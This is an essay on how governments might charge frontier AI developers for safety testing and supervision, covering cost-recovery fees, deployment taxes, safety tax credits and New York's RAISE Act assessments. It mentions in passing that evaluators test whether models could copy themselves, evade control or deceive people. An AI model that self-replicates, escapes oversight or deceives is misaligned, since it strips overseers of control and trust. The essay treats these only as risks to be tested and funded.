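# Charging AI developers for safety research and oversight: deployment taxes and evaluation fees

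## What the charges are and who pays for AI safety work now

A safety charge is a compulsory payment that a government collects from companies that build advanced AI models. It can cover the public cost of managing the models' risks, or push companies to weigh those risks when they decide what to build and sell. The money might pay for testing models, supervising developers, or researching how to make AI systems safer. Taxpayers, foundations and developers who spend voluntarily now pay for nearly all of this work.

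The economic argument for a charge is that selling access to an AI model can create external costs, meaning harm or a risk of harm to people outside the transaction. The company and its customer share the benefit of the sale. But if someone uses the model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear the loss, and the model's price doesn't reflect it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) examines several external costs of AI, including security failures, catastrophic risk, lost jobs, lost privacy and higher electricity bills near data centers.

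Governments also spend money and attention preparing for such harms. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, describes what followed the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two models that were much better at carrying out cyberattacks than earlier ones. Within days, the White House formed a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. Weeks later, the federal agency that protects critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos. The public paid for this rushed response, and would also have paid for calmer preparation.

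A tax funds general public spending, and the taxpayer receives nothing specific in return. A fee pays for something the payer receives or makes necessary, such as a license, an inspection or the operation of its regulator. The name a legislature gives a payment does not always determine which it is, so "charge" is a useful word for both.

### Evaluations, frontier models and two meanings of "high-risk"

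An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how it behaves. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, studies how far models can assist with cyberattacks, how well their safeguards hold up, and whether they could copy themselves or evade attempts to control them. The term "evaluation" often also covers audits, in which an outsider checks whether a developer follows its own safety rules. The outsider is called an evaluator and can be public or private.

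Running a ready-made test costs relatively little. Most of the cost of an evaluation is skilled labor, which IFP puts at about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads. Evaluators first have to build tests that are relevant to real attacks or real weapons. They then have to find the supporting software that gets the best performance from a model, because a weak setup makes a dangerous model look harmless. Afterward, IFP explains, staff read hundreds of pages of the model's working to see whether it solved a task by brute force, or failed only because the question was faulty.

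Several US laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the arithmetic steps that the developer's computers perform in training. Legislators chose this measure because anyone with the records can count operations, and there is no direct way to measure how dangerous a model is. California and New York also set a revenue threshold, defining a "large frontier developer" as one whose corporate group has annual revenue above $500 million.

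"High-risk" has two meanings, which cover different companies. In the EU AI Act it describes a sensitive use. A system that sorts job applications, scores people for credit or helps to run critical infrastructure can be high-risk however small and simple it is. In debates about US frontier laws, the phrase usually refers to a very capable model, one that might help with a biological weapon or escape its developer's control, whatever its customers mostly use it for. The EU Act classes such models separately, as general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a status it presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

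Anyone drafting a tax on "high-risk AI" must choose whether "high-risk" refers to how a system is used or to what a model can do. Under the first definition, a small firm that sells hiring software could be taxed, while a frontier developer whose model mostly writes code and emails might owe nothing. Under the second, only a handful of very large companies would pay. Testing a hiring tool for discrimination also takes different skills from testing a model for knowledge of pathogens. The charges that matter for frontier safety work use the second definition.

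### Who pays now

In the United States, the main public tester is a small center within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the AI Safety Institute, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The budget papers still use the name CAISI. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and assessments of rival countries' systems, which would be awkward to charge to American developers.

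Congress directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI work for fiscal 2026, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal appropriations. IFP puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million because it adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), still gave the figure as $10 million a year and reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

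The administration has asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The same request would shrink the agency that houses CAISI, cutting NIST's laboratory programs from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and the House's version of the budget gave the laboratories slightly less than that. Testing funded by general taxation competes for money every year with the agency's other work, which is one of the practical arguments for giving testing its own source of income.

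Larger sums have been proposed, but only as authorizations, which let Congress spend up to a set amount if the appropriations committees provide the money. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte to put the center into law, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A much broader draft, by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

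IFP estimated what CAISI would need to carry out the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan gives it. A limited center that runs basic evaluations would need $26 million a year, close to the 2027 request. A center equipped for every task would need up to $84 million. Of that, $24.6 million would go to building evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million to running evaluations and monitoring the field. Briefing, coordination and recruiting expertise would take about the same amount as running and monitoring, and support staff, overheads, contracts and computing would make up the rest. IFP wants the center to grow, and it applied one salary rate to every employee, which by its own account overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers. The estimate is still useful as an order of magnitude because it is based on conversations with evaluation organizations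 and on staffing at comparable bodies.

Britain spends several times what the United States does. DSIT, the science and technology department that used to house AISI, allotted it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the following four years. The £240 million often quoted in the press is the total for those four years, but a Bloomberg column in Mint sets it beside the annual £66 million as though AISI had both. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million without saying what period it covers. Spread evenly over the same four years, it would bring AISI's funding to about £90 million a year.

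The AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, employs more than 100 technical staff and tests leading models before release. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, so its cash budget probably understates what its work costs the taxpayer. Although it is the best-funded tester of frontier models, its dealings with developers are voluntary, as the Mint column points out, and it has no enforcement powers.

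Parts of the industry want these public budgets to grow. ABC News noted that OpenAI had asked policymakers for more money for the American center, and the British trade association techUK had requested more for AISI in its submission before the Budget. Developers benefit from a credible public tester because customers trust its results more than the developers' own. That weakens the case for making the public alone pay for one, and suggests that some developers might accept a charge if the money went to a competent body.

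Philanthropic and company money is often combined with public funds, as in the Alignment Project, a research grant program run by the AI Security Institute (AISI). My Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* lists among its backers the Canadian government's safety institute, the philanthropic funders Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures, and Amazon's cloud business. AISI announced that by February 2026 new partners had brought the total to £27 million and the program had chosen 60 research projects to fund. Though respectable for a young field, that total is small compared with a single year of AISI's own budget.

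Developers also contribute in kind. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, twice the £100 million that the Treasury is putting into it. The credits are worth their full price to the lab, but the companies bear only the cost of running the models, which may be much lower. The companies also chose the recipient and the amount, which they could not do under a compulsory charge. Developers also pay for safety teams and tests of their own models, and quite possibly spend more on these than any government does. None of the official figures covers that spending. It is also hard to separate from commercial spending, since work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it sell better.

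All these sums are tiny compared with the industry's own spending. The British peer Mike Dixon, quoted in Computer Weekly in July 2026, put the leading global companies' spending for the year at about £500 billion. At that rate, they spend the equivalent of AISI's £66 million in a little over an hour.

Dixon's figure is a politician's round number, but even if the true figure were a tenth as large, AISI's budget would be little more than 0.1 percent of it. We also can't tell from the size of an investment how much testing it requires. Still, the comparison shows that a charge large enough to pay for today's public testers would be a trivial burden for companies of this size. Objections to a modest fee therefore have to be about who controls the money, whether the testing is any good, or how the fee affects smaller developers.

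### Three families of charge

A cost-recovery fee covers what a regulator spends on supervising the companies that pay it, as New York's assessment on large frontier developers is meant to do. An evaluation fee pays for testing a particular model or auditing a particular developer. A developer owes a deployment tax when it releases or sells access to a model that meets a risk or size criterion.

The three kinds of charge differ most in how the amount is set. The regulator's budget determines a cost-recovery fee, and the evaluator's bill determines an evaluation fee. A legislature can set a deployment tax to raise a chosen sum, or try to match it to the costs the model imposes on others, which would make it what economists call a corrective tax. A developer could owe all three charges in the same year.

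### AI taxes with other aims

Most of the AI taxes in the news are not safety charges. Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time, stock-based tax on large AI companies to start a publicly owned investment fund. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed that technology firms contribute to an AI Horizon Fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental repair. Both proposals aim to spread the gains from AI or to compensate people who lose out because of it.

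Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue in *Position* for a token tax, a surcharge on the use of a model at the point of sale. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and developers commonly bill by the token. At a rate of 10 percent, $1 of tokens would yield 10 cents for the government of the country where the customer uses the model. The paper's concerns are economic: shrinking revenue from taxes on work, falling living standards, citizens with less influence over their governments, and a wider gap between rich and poor countries.

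The difference between the two kinds of charge would show if every frontier model became provably safe. Regulators would have little left to supervise and evaluators little to test, so the fees would shrink toward nothing, and a corrective tax on the risk of harm would fall to zero. Companies would still owe Sanders's tax, because it depends on what they are worth. If instead AI put nobody out of work but could still help to start an epidemic, the token tax would lose much of its justification, but safety charges would still be justified.

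Actual proposals can blur this distinction. Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI: to correct harmful activity, to redistribute its costs and gains, and to fund the capacity to regulate it. A single tax can serve more than one of these purposes. A government could, for example, spend the proceeds of a token tax on evaluators. But unless the law earmarks a share for them, the money goes into general revenue and the evaluators still depend on yearly appropriations.

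The two purposes also require very different amounts of money, so a tax rate that suits one would be far too high or too low for the other. US federal taxes on wages bring in trillions of dollars a year, and replacing even one percent of that would take hundreds of times the $84 million that IFP estimates for a fully equipped CAISI.

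## Deciding which costs developers should bear

Governments already charge airlines, banks and nuclear plants for supervising them, and officials have written rules for dividing the cost. The New Zealand Ministry of Transport's *Transport Regulatory System Funding Principles* (2018) starts from who benefits. A license is a private good because one company gets it, so that company pays a fee. Monitoring an industry is a club good because every company gains from operating in a system that people trust, so the group shares the cost through a levy. Work that helps people far beyond the industry is a public good, and taxpayers fund it.

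The ministry then asks who creates the risk. Airlines and shipping companies enter the transport system for their own gain and expose other people to danger, so the ministry puts most of the cost of managing that danger on them, even though the public benefits too. Asking both questions about frontier AI distinguishes four costs.

| Cost | Who causes it | Who benefits | Charge that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
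| Testing one model | The developer releasing it | The developer, its customers and the public | Evaluation fee |
| Running the supervisor | All the developers it supervises | Those developers and the public | Cost-recovery fee, shared among them |
| Research useful to everyone | The industry as a whole | Every developer, at home or abroad, and the public | None (general taxation), or a tax with earmarked revenue |
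| Expected harm to the public | The developer, and people who misuse the model | Nobody, since the government supplies no service | Corrective tax |

### Testing one model and running the supervisor

A developer that brings out a new model creates the cost of testing it. If the law requires the test before release, the developer also gets permission to sell the model. Under the Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-25 Revised* (2017), US federal agencies must normally recover the full cost of such a service. They needn't assign any of it to taxpayers if the public benefits only as a by-product. GAO's *Federal User Fees* (2015), a study by Congress's audit office, describes how engine manufacturers, for example, pay the Environmental Protection Agency to certify that their engines meet emission limits. The manufacturers can then sell the engines, and everyone else gets cleaner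 air.

The sums are modest. At IFP's rate of $350,000 a year for each technical employee, a team of four that spends three months on one model costs $350,000, excluding computing. But the case for charging developers is weaker for the tests that governments run now. When CAISI measures how well a model can break into computers, the government is the main customer, because the developer takes part voluntarily and officials use the result to prepare the country's defenses.

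The New Zealand ministry warns that operators who pay for an audit by the hour will try to avoid or rush it. An AI developer billed by the hour would have the same reason to object when evaluators spend another week reading a model's reasoning. A fixed price per test, or a pooled fund, removes that motive.

Supervisors mostly do work that isn't for any one company, such as writing technical standards, reading incident reports and looking for developers who break the rules. According to GAO, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bills each plant by the hour for that plant's licensing and inspections, then spreads its other regulatory costs over all license holders through an annual fee. At the time of GAO's study, Congress required the commission to recover about 90 percent of its budget through these fees.

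Taxpayers should still pay for some of the work. The New Zealand Ministry of Transport charges the industry for technical standards, monitoring and enforcement, but not for advising ministers or designing the system as a whole. An AI supervisor's costs would divide similarly. IFP estimated that a fully equipped CAISI would cost $84 million, including $38.3 million for building and running evaluations, writing standards and monitoring the field. If the center became a supervisor, developers could fairly pay most of the $38.3 million, plus a share of the overheads. Taxpayers should pay for briefing the rest of the government and testing Chinese models.

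### Safety research and expected harm

The cost of safety research is harder to assign. If one laboratory pays to develop a method for detecting deception in a model and then publishes it, every other developer can use it for free. The law professor Yonathan Arbel calls this the "appropriability problem" in *Catalytic Regulation* (2026).

Under US rules on fees, an agency should not charge for a service when it can't readily identify who benefits and the service mainly helps the general public, which suggests that taxpayers should bear these costs. But Congress has charged an industry when its products create the need for the service. Tobacco companies pay the whole cost of the Food and Drug Administration's tobacco center, including its scientific work and its campaigns to warn people about smoking.

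A designer can limit the fee to what the supervisor needs to do its job. The Office of Management and Budget includes research and standard-setting in the full cost of a service, so the supervisor's fee can cover developing a better test of a model's hacking skills. A university grant for studying why models deceive people is much harder to present as a service to developers. If a legislature wants developers to fund basic research, it should openly tax them and earmark the money for it.

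Expected harm doesn't appear in any agency's budget. Suppose a model adds a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a disaster that would cost $100 billion. The expected harm is $10 million a year, even in years when nothing happens. A fee can't recover this cost, because fees pay for services and the government has supplied none. Either a corrective tax or legal liability for harm that actually occurs can make the developer bear it.

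A developer can owe both a supervision fee and a corrective tax without paying twice, as long as the tax covers only the risk that remains after supervision. Faivre and Cen think that a tax may be a poor fit for violations of people's rights, such as discrimination, and a government that wants to stop discrimination should ban it rather than set a price for it.

### The case for charging developers

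The polluter-pays principle holds that whoever creates a risk should pay to manage it. New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries (2018), which protects the country's farms and fisheries, hopes that charges will also encourage businesses to reduce the risks they create. Charges can do this only if safer businesses pay less. A flat fee of $5 million a year for every developer may be fair to taxpayers, but it gives developers no reason to be more careful.

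The beneficiary-pays principle doesn't depend on blame. The Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to charge for services that contribute to public confidence in a business, such as insuring bank deposits. A respected AI supervisor would similarly contribute to public confidence in developers.

Faivre and Cen point out that the people who bear AI's costs are usually not the people who profit from it. Taxpayers gain little of the profit, yet even those who never use a model help pay the evaluators' salaries. Governments tax developers' profits, but they also tax the profits of law firms, which don't need a government laboratory to test their work.

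A charge could also fund testing so that it does not have to compete for appropriations every year. GAO found that regular fees on a whole industry can give an agency predictable revenue, and Faivre and Cen argue that a tax on the AI sector could do the same.

Fees don't guarantee an agency stable funding. Unless a statute provides otherwise, US agencies must hand the fees they collect to the Treasury, and Congress sometimes requires an appropriation before an agency can spend them. GAO's *Federal User Fees* (2013) addresses another problem, unstable fee revenue. With so few frontier developers, a charge on each release could bring in a lot one year and almost nothing the next. A legislature can avoid this by fixing the total first and then dividing it among the companies.

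### The case for general taxation

Safety knowledge is a public good, so companies left to themselves will produce too little of it. That is a reason for governments to fund it, but they could use any tax to do so, including one on developers. The argument for general taxation is that almost everyone benefits, and a broad tax collects a little from each person. This argument is much stronger for basic research than for supervising a handful of companies.

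AI also brings benefits that developers aren't paid for. If a model helps a scientist find a new drug, patients may gain far more than the developer earned from the scientist's subscription. Economists would normally want to encourage such activity, but a tax on each use discourages it.

How much a charge discourages use of AI depends on its form. An annual fee of a few million dollars doesn't rise when a customer sends one more query, so it gives a large developer little reason to raise prices or serve fewer people. A percentage tax on sales grows with use, so policymakers would need to estimate both AI's harms and the benefits developers don't capture to set the rate properly.

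A supervisor funded by the companies it watches may also become reluctant to upset them. GAO advises agencies to explain how they calculate and spend their fees and to consult the public as well as the payers, partly because fee funding can look like undue influence. Under general taxation, developers can still lobby the legislators who vote on the budget, but no developer can threaten to withhold its payment. A compulsory fee with an amount fixed by law has the same advantage, so I don't think the risk of influence alone justifies sparing developers the cost of their own supervision.

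### Paying developers through a tax credit

A government could instead pay developers to do more safety work. Arbel argued in April 2026 that subsidies are more likely to pass in the United States than mandates, because legislators can support them without restricting American companies.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had proposed a 25 percent tax credit a year earlier. ARI lobbied Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget package, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). Under ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a developer claiming the credit would have to spend more on qualifying research than in the previous year, publish its findings with redactions for security, and have a published policy on how it assesses and manages risks. Eight fields would qualify, from alignment and security to data privacy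 and "human-AI collaboration". The tax authorities would run the scheme, which would expire after ten years.

American companies can already claim a tax credit for research. Compute Law Blog's *Research and development tax rules for AI companies* puts it at up to 20 percent of spending above a base amount, or 14 percent under a simpler method. The credit is the same whether the research makes a model safer or more powerful. ARI's credit would make safety research cheaper relative to other research.

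Iskandar Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, illustrates ARI's proposal with an imaginary developer, Matrix, which earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. A 25 percent credit on that research would be $10 million. A tax credit normally comes off the tax bill itself, so the Treasury would lose $10 million. But Haykel treats the $10 million as income on which Matrix owes no tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21 percent, that saves Matrix only $2.1 million, or about 5 cents per dollar of research. Congress would have to specify which treatment it intended.

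The requirement to exceed last year's spending is meant to reward only new research. But Haykel's example applies the 25 percent to all qualifying spending, so the rule works as a threshold. If Matrix had spent $39 million the year before, an extra $1 million of research would bring in the entire subsidy.

| Form of the subsidy | Cost to the Treasury | Cost per extra dollar of research |
|---|---|---|
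| 25% credit on all qualifying spending | $10 million | $10.00 |
| Tax exemption for $10 million of income | $2.1 million | $2.10 |
| 25% credit on the increase only | $250,000 | $0.25 |

These figures are based on the generous assumption that the subsidy caused the whole increase. The full credit buys as much new research as $10 million in well-spent grants only if at least $10 million of Matrix's $40 million pays for work that Matrix would not otherwise have done.

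Crediting only the increase looks far cheaper, but this year's spending then becomes next year's baseline. An extra $1 million earns Matrix $250,000 now but reduces its next credit by $250,000 if its spending keeps growing, so the company gains little more than a year's interest on that money. A baseline that the company's later spending can't change, such as its spending in a fixed past year, would avoid this.

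A developer that makes a loss owes no income tax, so Haykel suggests that the credit could be refundable or that companies could sell it. A refundable credit is in effect a cash grant, and ARI's memo contains no cap on the total. If developers claimed $1 billion of qualifying research, a true 25 percent credit would cost $250 million, about nine times the administration's request for CAISI in 2027.

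### Eyal and Arbel's four-part plan

Arbel and the tax scholar Mirit Eyal, both at the University of Alabama, propose combining rewards with penalties in their draft *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025). In the abstract, which appears in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*, they attribute the shortage of safety investment to external costs. Doron Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron, describes the proposal's four parts in his review of the draft.

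The plan begins with tax breaks for safety research, including alignment, interpretability and tests of how well models withstand attacks. These are based on the tax credit in the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged companies to develop treatments for rare diseases. Arbel argues that drug companies already had money, and that the credit changed where they spent each additional dollar. He thinks AI developers need a similar incentive, and cites OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its computing power to a safety team that, by his account, got 1 or 2 percent.

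Hundreds of orphan drugs won approval in the decades after the Orphan Drug Act. But the act also gave their makers seven years of exclusive sales, so the number of approvals isn't a measure of the tax credit's effect alone.

Customers would also get a credit for buying AI products that meet recognized safety standards. Arbel has since suggested 10 percent of the price of tokens as a possible rate. The credit would give foreign developers who want American customers a reason to meet the standards, but at that rate $10 billion of certified sales would cost the Treasury $1 billion, much of it for purchases that customers would have made anyway. A government could create the same price difference, and raise money, by taxing tokens at 10 percent and exempting certified models.

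The third part is a set of escalating penalties. Developers would pay tax surcharges for preventable safety risks, and would have to repay earlier tax breaks if their systems caused serious failures. The fourth part would use the revenue to fund independent safety research and better safety benchmarks.

Funding research from penalties in this way gives researchers money that developers don't control, but penalties are a poor main source of income. They raise no money if they deter bad behavior, and otherwise the money arrives after the accident that the research might have prevented. A laboratory can't hire people for five-year projects on that basis, so the fund would need a guaranteed minimum from a regular charge or from taxpayers.

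The plan changed before publication. The 2026 version of *Racing to Safety*, by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, describes three mechanisms and proposes funding public safety work by recapturing tax benefits from unsafe developers. Recapture is probably easier to defend politically than a new surcharge. It is also weaker, because the government can take back only what a developer has received, and a reckless company that never claimed a safety credit would have none to return.

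### Relabeled work and research that would have happened anyway

A developer could easily collect ARI's credit without doing anything new. Suppose Matrix spends $100 million on making its models more reliable, in addition to its $40 million of safety research. The next year its engineers do the same work, but its accountants move $20 million of the reliability budget into "AI safety", which ARI defines to include robustness. Matrix's qualifying spending rises to $60 million, which passes the threshold, and it claims a $15 million credit.

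Arbel acknowledges that safety and capability are hard to separate, and that scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable. He argues that developers already have every reason to invest in capability, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy would be irrational and would harm their reputations. He may be right about diversion, but Matrix only relabels work it was already doing, and $15 million is enough to justify a lot of accounting work.

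ARI's publication rule offers better protection because a developer that claimed the credit for valuable capability research would have to reveal the findings to its competitors. The rule does less to stop claims for routine testing that nobody wants to copy, and allowing extensive redactions would weaken it further.

Eyal and Arbel would start with broad but verifiable categories of spending and refine them as the field matures, with audits of companies' claims. Narotzki warns that tax officials may lack the expertise to judge those claims. Drug regulators can check whether a medicine treats a particular rare disease, but AI safety has no equally clear endpoint. Approving projects in advance would help, because a technical agency could reject ordinary product work before any money was paid.

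Even with perfect labels, Congress could end up rewarding safety research that would have happened anyway. A developer that doubles in size will probably enlarge its safety team too, and so pass ARI's test without changing its priorities. Congress could instead reward a rise in safety's share of all research spending, so that a company that expanded everything equally would earn nothing. The research credit in Eyal and Arbel's plan has the same problem, but its penalties don't, because they pay developers nothing.

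Economic models are another reason for caution about subsidies. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) studies developers that trade safety against performance, and finds that subsidizing the more safety-conscious ones doesn't reliably improve safety when they differ little from their competitors. A credit restricted to safety research is more targeted than the support in that model, but less so if developers relabel other work as safety research.

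Charging developers doesn't automatically improve safety. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which extra resources can improve safety when few companies compete, because each has enough to work on both safety and speed. Dziuda, one of the researchers, concludes that taxing or restricting resources isn't always the answer.

Neither form of subsidy pays for testing models or supervising developers, and both would add to that work because someone must certify the products and check the research claims. This requires the same specialists that public evaluators already struggle to hire.

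## Setting a fee that covers the cost of supervision

To charge a cost-recovery fee, the government first sets the supervisor's budget, then decides which companies pay, divides the total among them, collects it in instalments, and corrects the bills once it knows the year's actual costs. New York already charges its utility companies this way, and the New York State Senate's *Costs and expenses of the commission and department* (2024) covers every step in enough detail for an AI supervisor to copy.

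New York's fiscal year starts on April 1. Before then, the head of the utility regulator estimates its total costs for the year, including staff benefits and overheads. By February 1 each company receives a bill:

bill = regulator's budget × (company's revenue ÷ revenue of all the companies)

Only revenue from inside the state counts, and the regulator ignores each company's first $500,000.

A company can pay the full fee by April 1, or half on March 10 and half on September 10. If costs change during the year, the regulator sends revised bills for the remaining payments. In the October after the year ends, it tells each company how its payments compare with its share of the actual costs. A company that has overpaid can choose a refund or a credit, and one that has underpaid has 30 days to make up the difference. Any company can demand a hearing about the amount.

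The legislature still has to appropriate the regulator's budget, and the companies' payments then reimburse the state treasury, so the regulator can pay its staff even when a company pays late. It also can't increase its budget by sending bigger bills.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York will charge AI developers too, starting January 1, 2027. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and all frontier developers to report serious safety incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act's final amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments put the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, in charge of writing the rules and give it enforcement powers.

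As introduced in January, section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and "paying the required share". The department must assess these developers "in pro rata shares" to cover the direct and indirect costs of administering the act. Accounts of the signed law describe the same duty. The local radio station WRFA reported that developers would have to register and pay assessments, and a compliance guide in the National Law Review, from the second half of November, tells them to track those payments.

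Only large frontier developers pay, but smaller ones must also report incidents, members of the public can submit reports, and the department has to run a system that receives them all. The large developers will therefore pay for some supervision of their smaller competitors. That seems reasonable while the sums are small, since collecting a charge from a start-up could cost almost as much as the charge raised.

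The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new unit within the department, will supervise developers. The act doesn't set its budget. WRFA reported that DIGIT's first full-time employee was Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act, and that more would join him and the department's existing technology specialists. At the $350,000 per technical employee that IFP used for CAISI, an office of ten would cost $3.5 million a year, and $20 million would pay for 57 people.

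DIGIT may get some of its expertise from outside. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a new research center at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. Donations and capital of $55 million support it. If DIGIT had to pay the center for those reviews, it could plausibly add the cost to the developers' bills, because reviewing frameworks is part of administering the act.

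The biggest gap in section 1428 is that it sets "pro rata" shares without specifying what they are proportional to. Under the law that funds the rest of the department, the New York State Senate's *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department* (2022), insurers pay in proportion to the premiums they collect in the state. For banks and virtual-currency firms, that law lets the superintendent who runs the department choose any proportions that are "just and reasonable". Section 1428 doesn't explicitly grant such discretion.

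The National Law Review's guide gives no formula for the shares, so a developer reading it could not work out its bill for 2027. DIGIT can supply a formula, because the act authorizes it to adopt rules. The department's record with virtual currency suggests that this could take a while. New York began licensing those firms in 2015, but the legislature authorized annual charges only in 2022, and the department's formula took effect in April 2023.

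If the AI fee formula is delayed, other industries could have to pay for AI oversight. Under the department's general funding law, the superintendent divides any operating expenses that the specific charges don't cover among insurers, banks and virtual-currency firms. The legislature wrote that clause before DIGIT existed and probably didn't have AI in mind, but its wording doesn't exclude the expenses of an AI office whose own charges fall short.

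The act is also vague about the consequences of not paying. A company that fails to file its disclosure statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. If a developer doesn't pay its assessment, DIGIT can hold a hearing and then levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed", which could mean collecting the debt or doubling it. The department can suspend the license of a bank or insurer that is 30 days late, but the RAISE Act doesn't create a license for developers. The ban on operating without paying is a much greater threat, but non-payment isn't among the violations for which the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million. The Paypers reported that a state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against developers that fail to register. A legislature copying section 1428 should name the official who can stop a developer from operating and say how late a payment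 must be before that official can act.

### Dividing $20 million among five firms

Suppose five developers with combined revenue of $400 billion must cover a supervisor's budget of $20 million. The formula for dividing the budget makes little difference to what the mid-sized firms owe, but a large difference to what the largest and smallest owe.

| Developer's annual revenue | Equal shares | Shares by revenue | Half equal, half by revenue |
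|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $4 million | $15 million | $9.5 million |
| $60 billion | $4 million | $3 million | $3.5 million |
| $30 billion | $4 million | $1.5 million | $2.75 million |
| $9 billion | $4 million | $450,000 | $2.225 million |
| $1 billion | $4 million | $50,000 | $2.025 million |

If developers pay in proportion to revenue, each pays $50 for every $1 million it earns. If they pay equal shares, the smallest pays $4,000 per $1 million and the largest about $13. Only the largest firm would prefer equal shares, because only its revenue is above the average of $80 billion. It would save $11 million a year, which gives it a reason to dispute the meaning of "pro rata".

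The case for equal shares is that some of the work is the same for every developer. Each large developer has one safety framework and normally sends DIGIT four summaries a year of the risks from using its own models internally, whether its revenue is $1 billion or $300 billion. But a company with more revenue probably has more models and more customers, so the supervisor will have more to monitor.

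A small fixed charge can cover the paperwork. If each of the five firms paid $250,000 and they split the remaining $18.75 million by revenue, the largest would pay about $14.3 million and the smallest about $297,000. The smallest firm would be paying for about one employee, which is a fair guess at the cost of supervising it. If the firms instead split half the budget equally, the smallest would pay for almost six employees.

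Revenue is the obvious base for the variable part of the fee because the RAISE Act already uses it to decide who counts as a large developer. The disclosure statement doesn't have to include revenue by default, but DIGIT may require any information it needs.

The act counts a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates, the companies under common ownership. This works well for setting a threshold but less well for dividing a bill among developers. If one corporate group owns two laboratories that each train frontier models, both are large developers and each is assigned the group's entire revenue, so a careless formula would count that revenue twice. The rule should require a single bill for each group.

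Group revenue can also include large sums from business unrelated to AI. Suppose only $15 billion of the largest firm's $300 billion comes from AI, while the other four firms earn all of their revenue from it. Dividing the bill by AI revenue would cut the largest firm's share from $15 million to $2.6 million and raise the $60 billion firm's from $3 million to $10.4 million. The largest firm would have a strong reason to classify its AI sales as something else, such as advertising or office software. For a fee of this size, group revenue from audited accounts is easier to defend, even though it is a poor measure of AI activity.

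New York could also follow its utility rules and count only revenue from within the state. The formula depends only on the firms' relative sizes, so this would change the bills only if some developers earned a larger fraction of their revenue in New York than others. That could happen if some sold mainly to New York's banks and others mainly to consumers around the world.

### The formula for virtual-currency firms

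The Department of Financial Services already uses a formula to charge the companies it licenses to trade or hold cryptocurrencies, and DIGIT could adapt it. The formula divides the cost of supervision into a "supervisory component," which varies with a firm's size, and a "regulatory component," which every firm shares equally.

The supervisory component covers the hours staff spend monitoring firms, processing changes to their licenses or businesses, and answering their questions. According to the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Definitions*, the department charges for these hours at the average cost of its examiners' pay and benefits, plus an amount for overheads that the superintendent chooses. It allocates half the hours by how much virtual currency each firm holds for customers and half by how many transactions the firm carries out in New York.

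For each measure, the department sorts the firms into small, medium and large. It assigns 5 percent of all supervisory hours to the small firms as a group, 15 percent to the medium firms and 30 percent to the large firms, so each measure accounts for half of the hours. Firms in the same group split their hours equally.

For example, suppose that supervising 20 firms costs $10 million, and that staff spend 40,000 hours on it at $150 an hour. The hours cost $6 million, which leaves $4 million for the regulatory component, or $200,000 per firm. If ten firms are small, six are medium and four are large, each measure adds the following:

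| Size group | Hours for the whole group | Hours per firm | Cost per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (10 firms) | 2,000 | 200 | $30,000 |
| Medium (6 firms) | 6,000 | 1,000 | $150,000 |
| Large (4 firms) | 12,000 | 3,000 | $450,000 |

A firm that is small on both measures owes $260,000, which is the $200,000 that every firm pays plus $30,000 for each measure. A firm that is large on both owes $1.1 million. The bill is $680,000 for a firm that stores a lot of currency but rarely trades it. The 20 bills total exactly $10 million.

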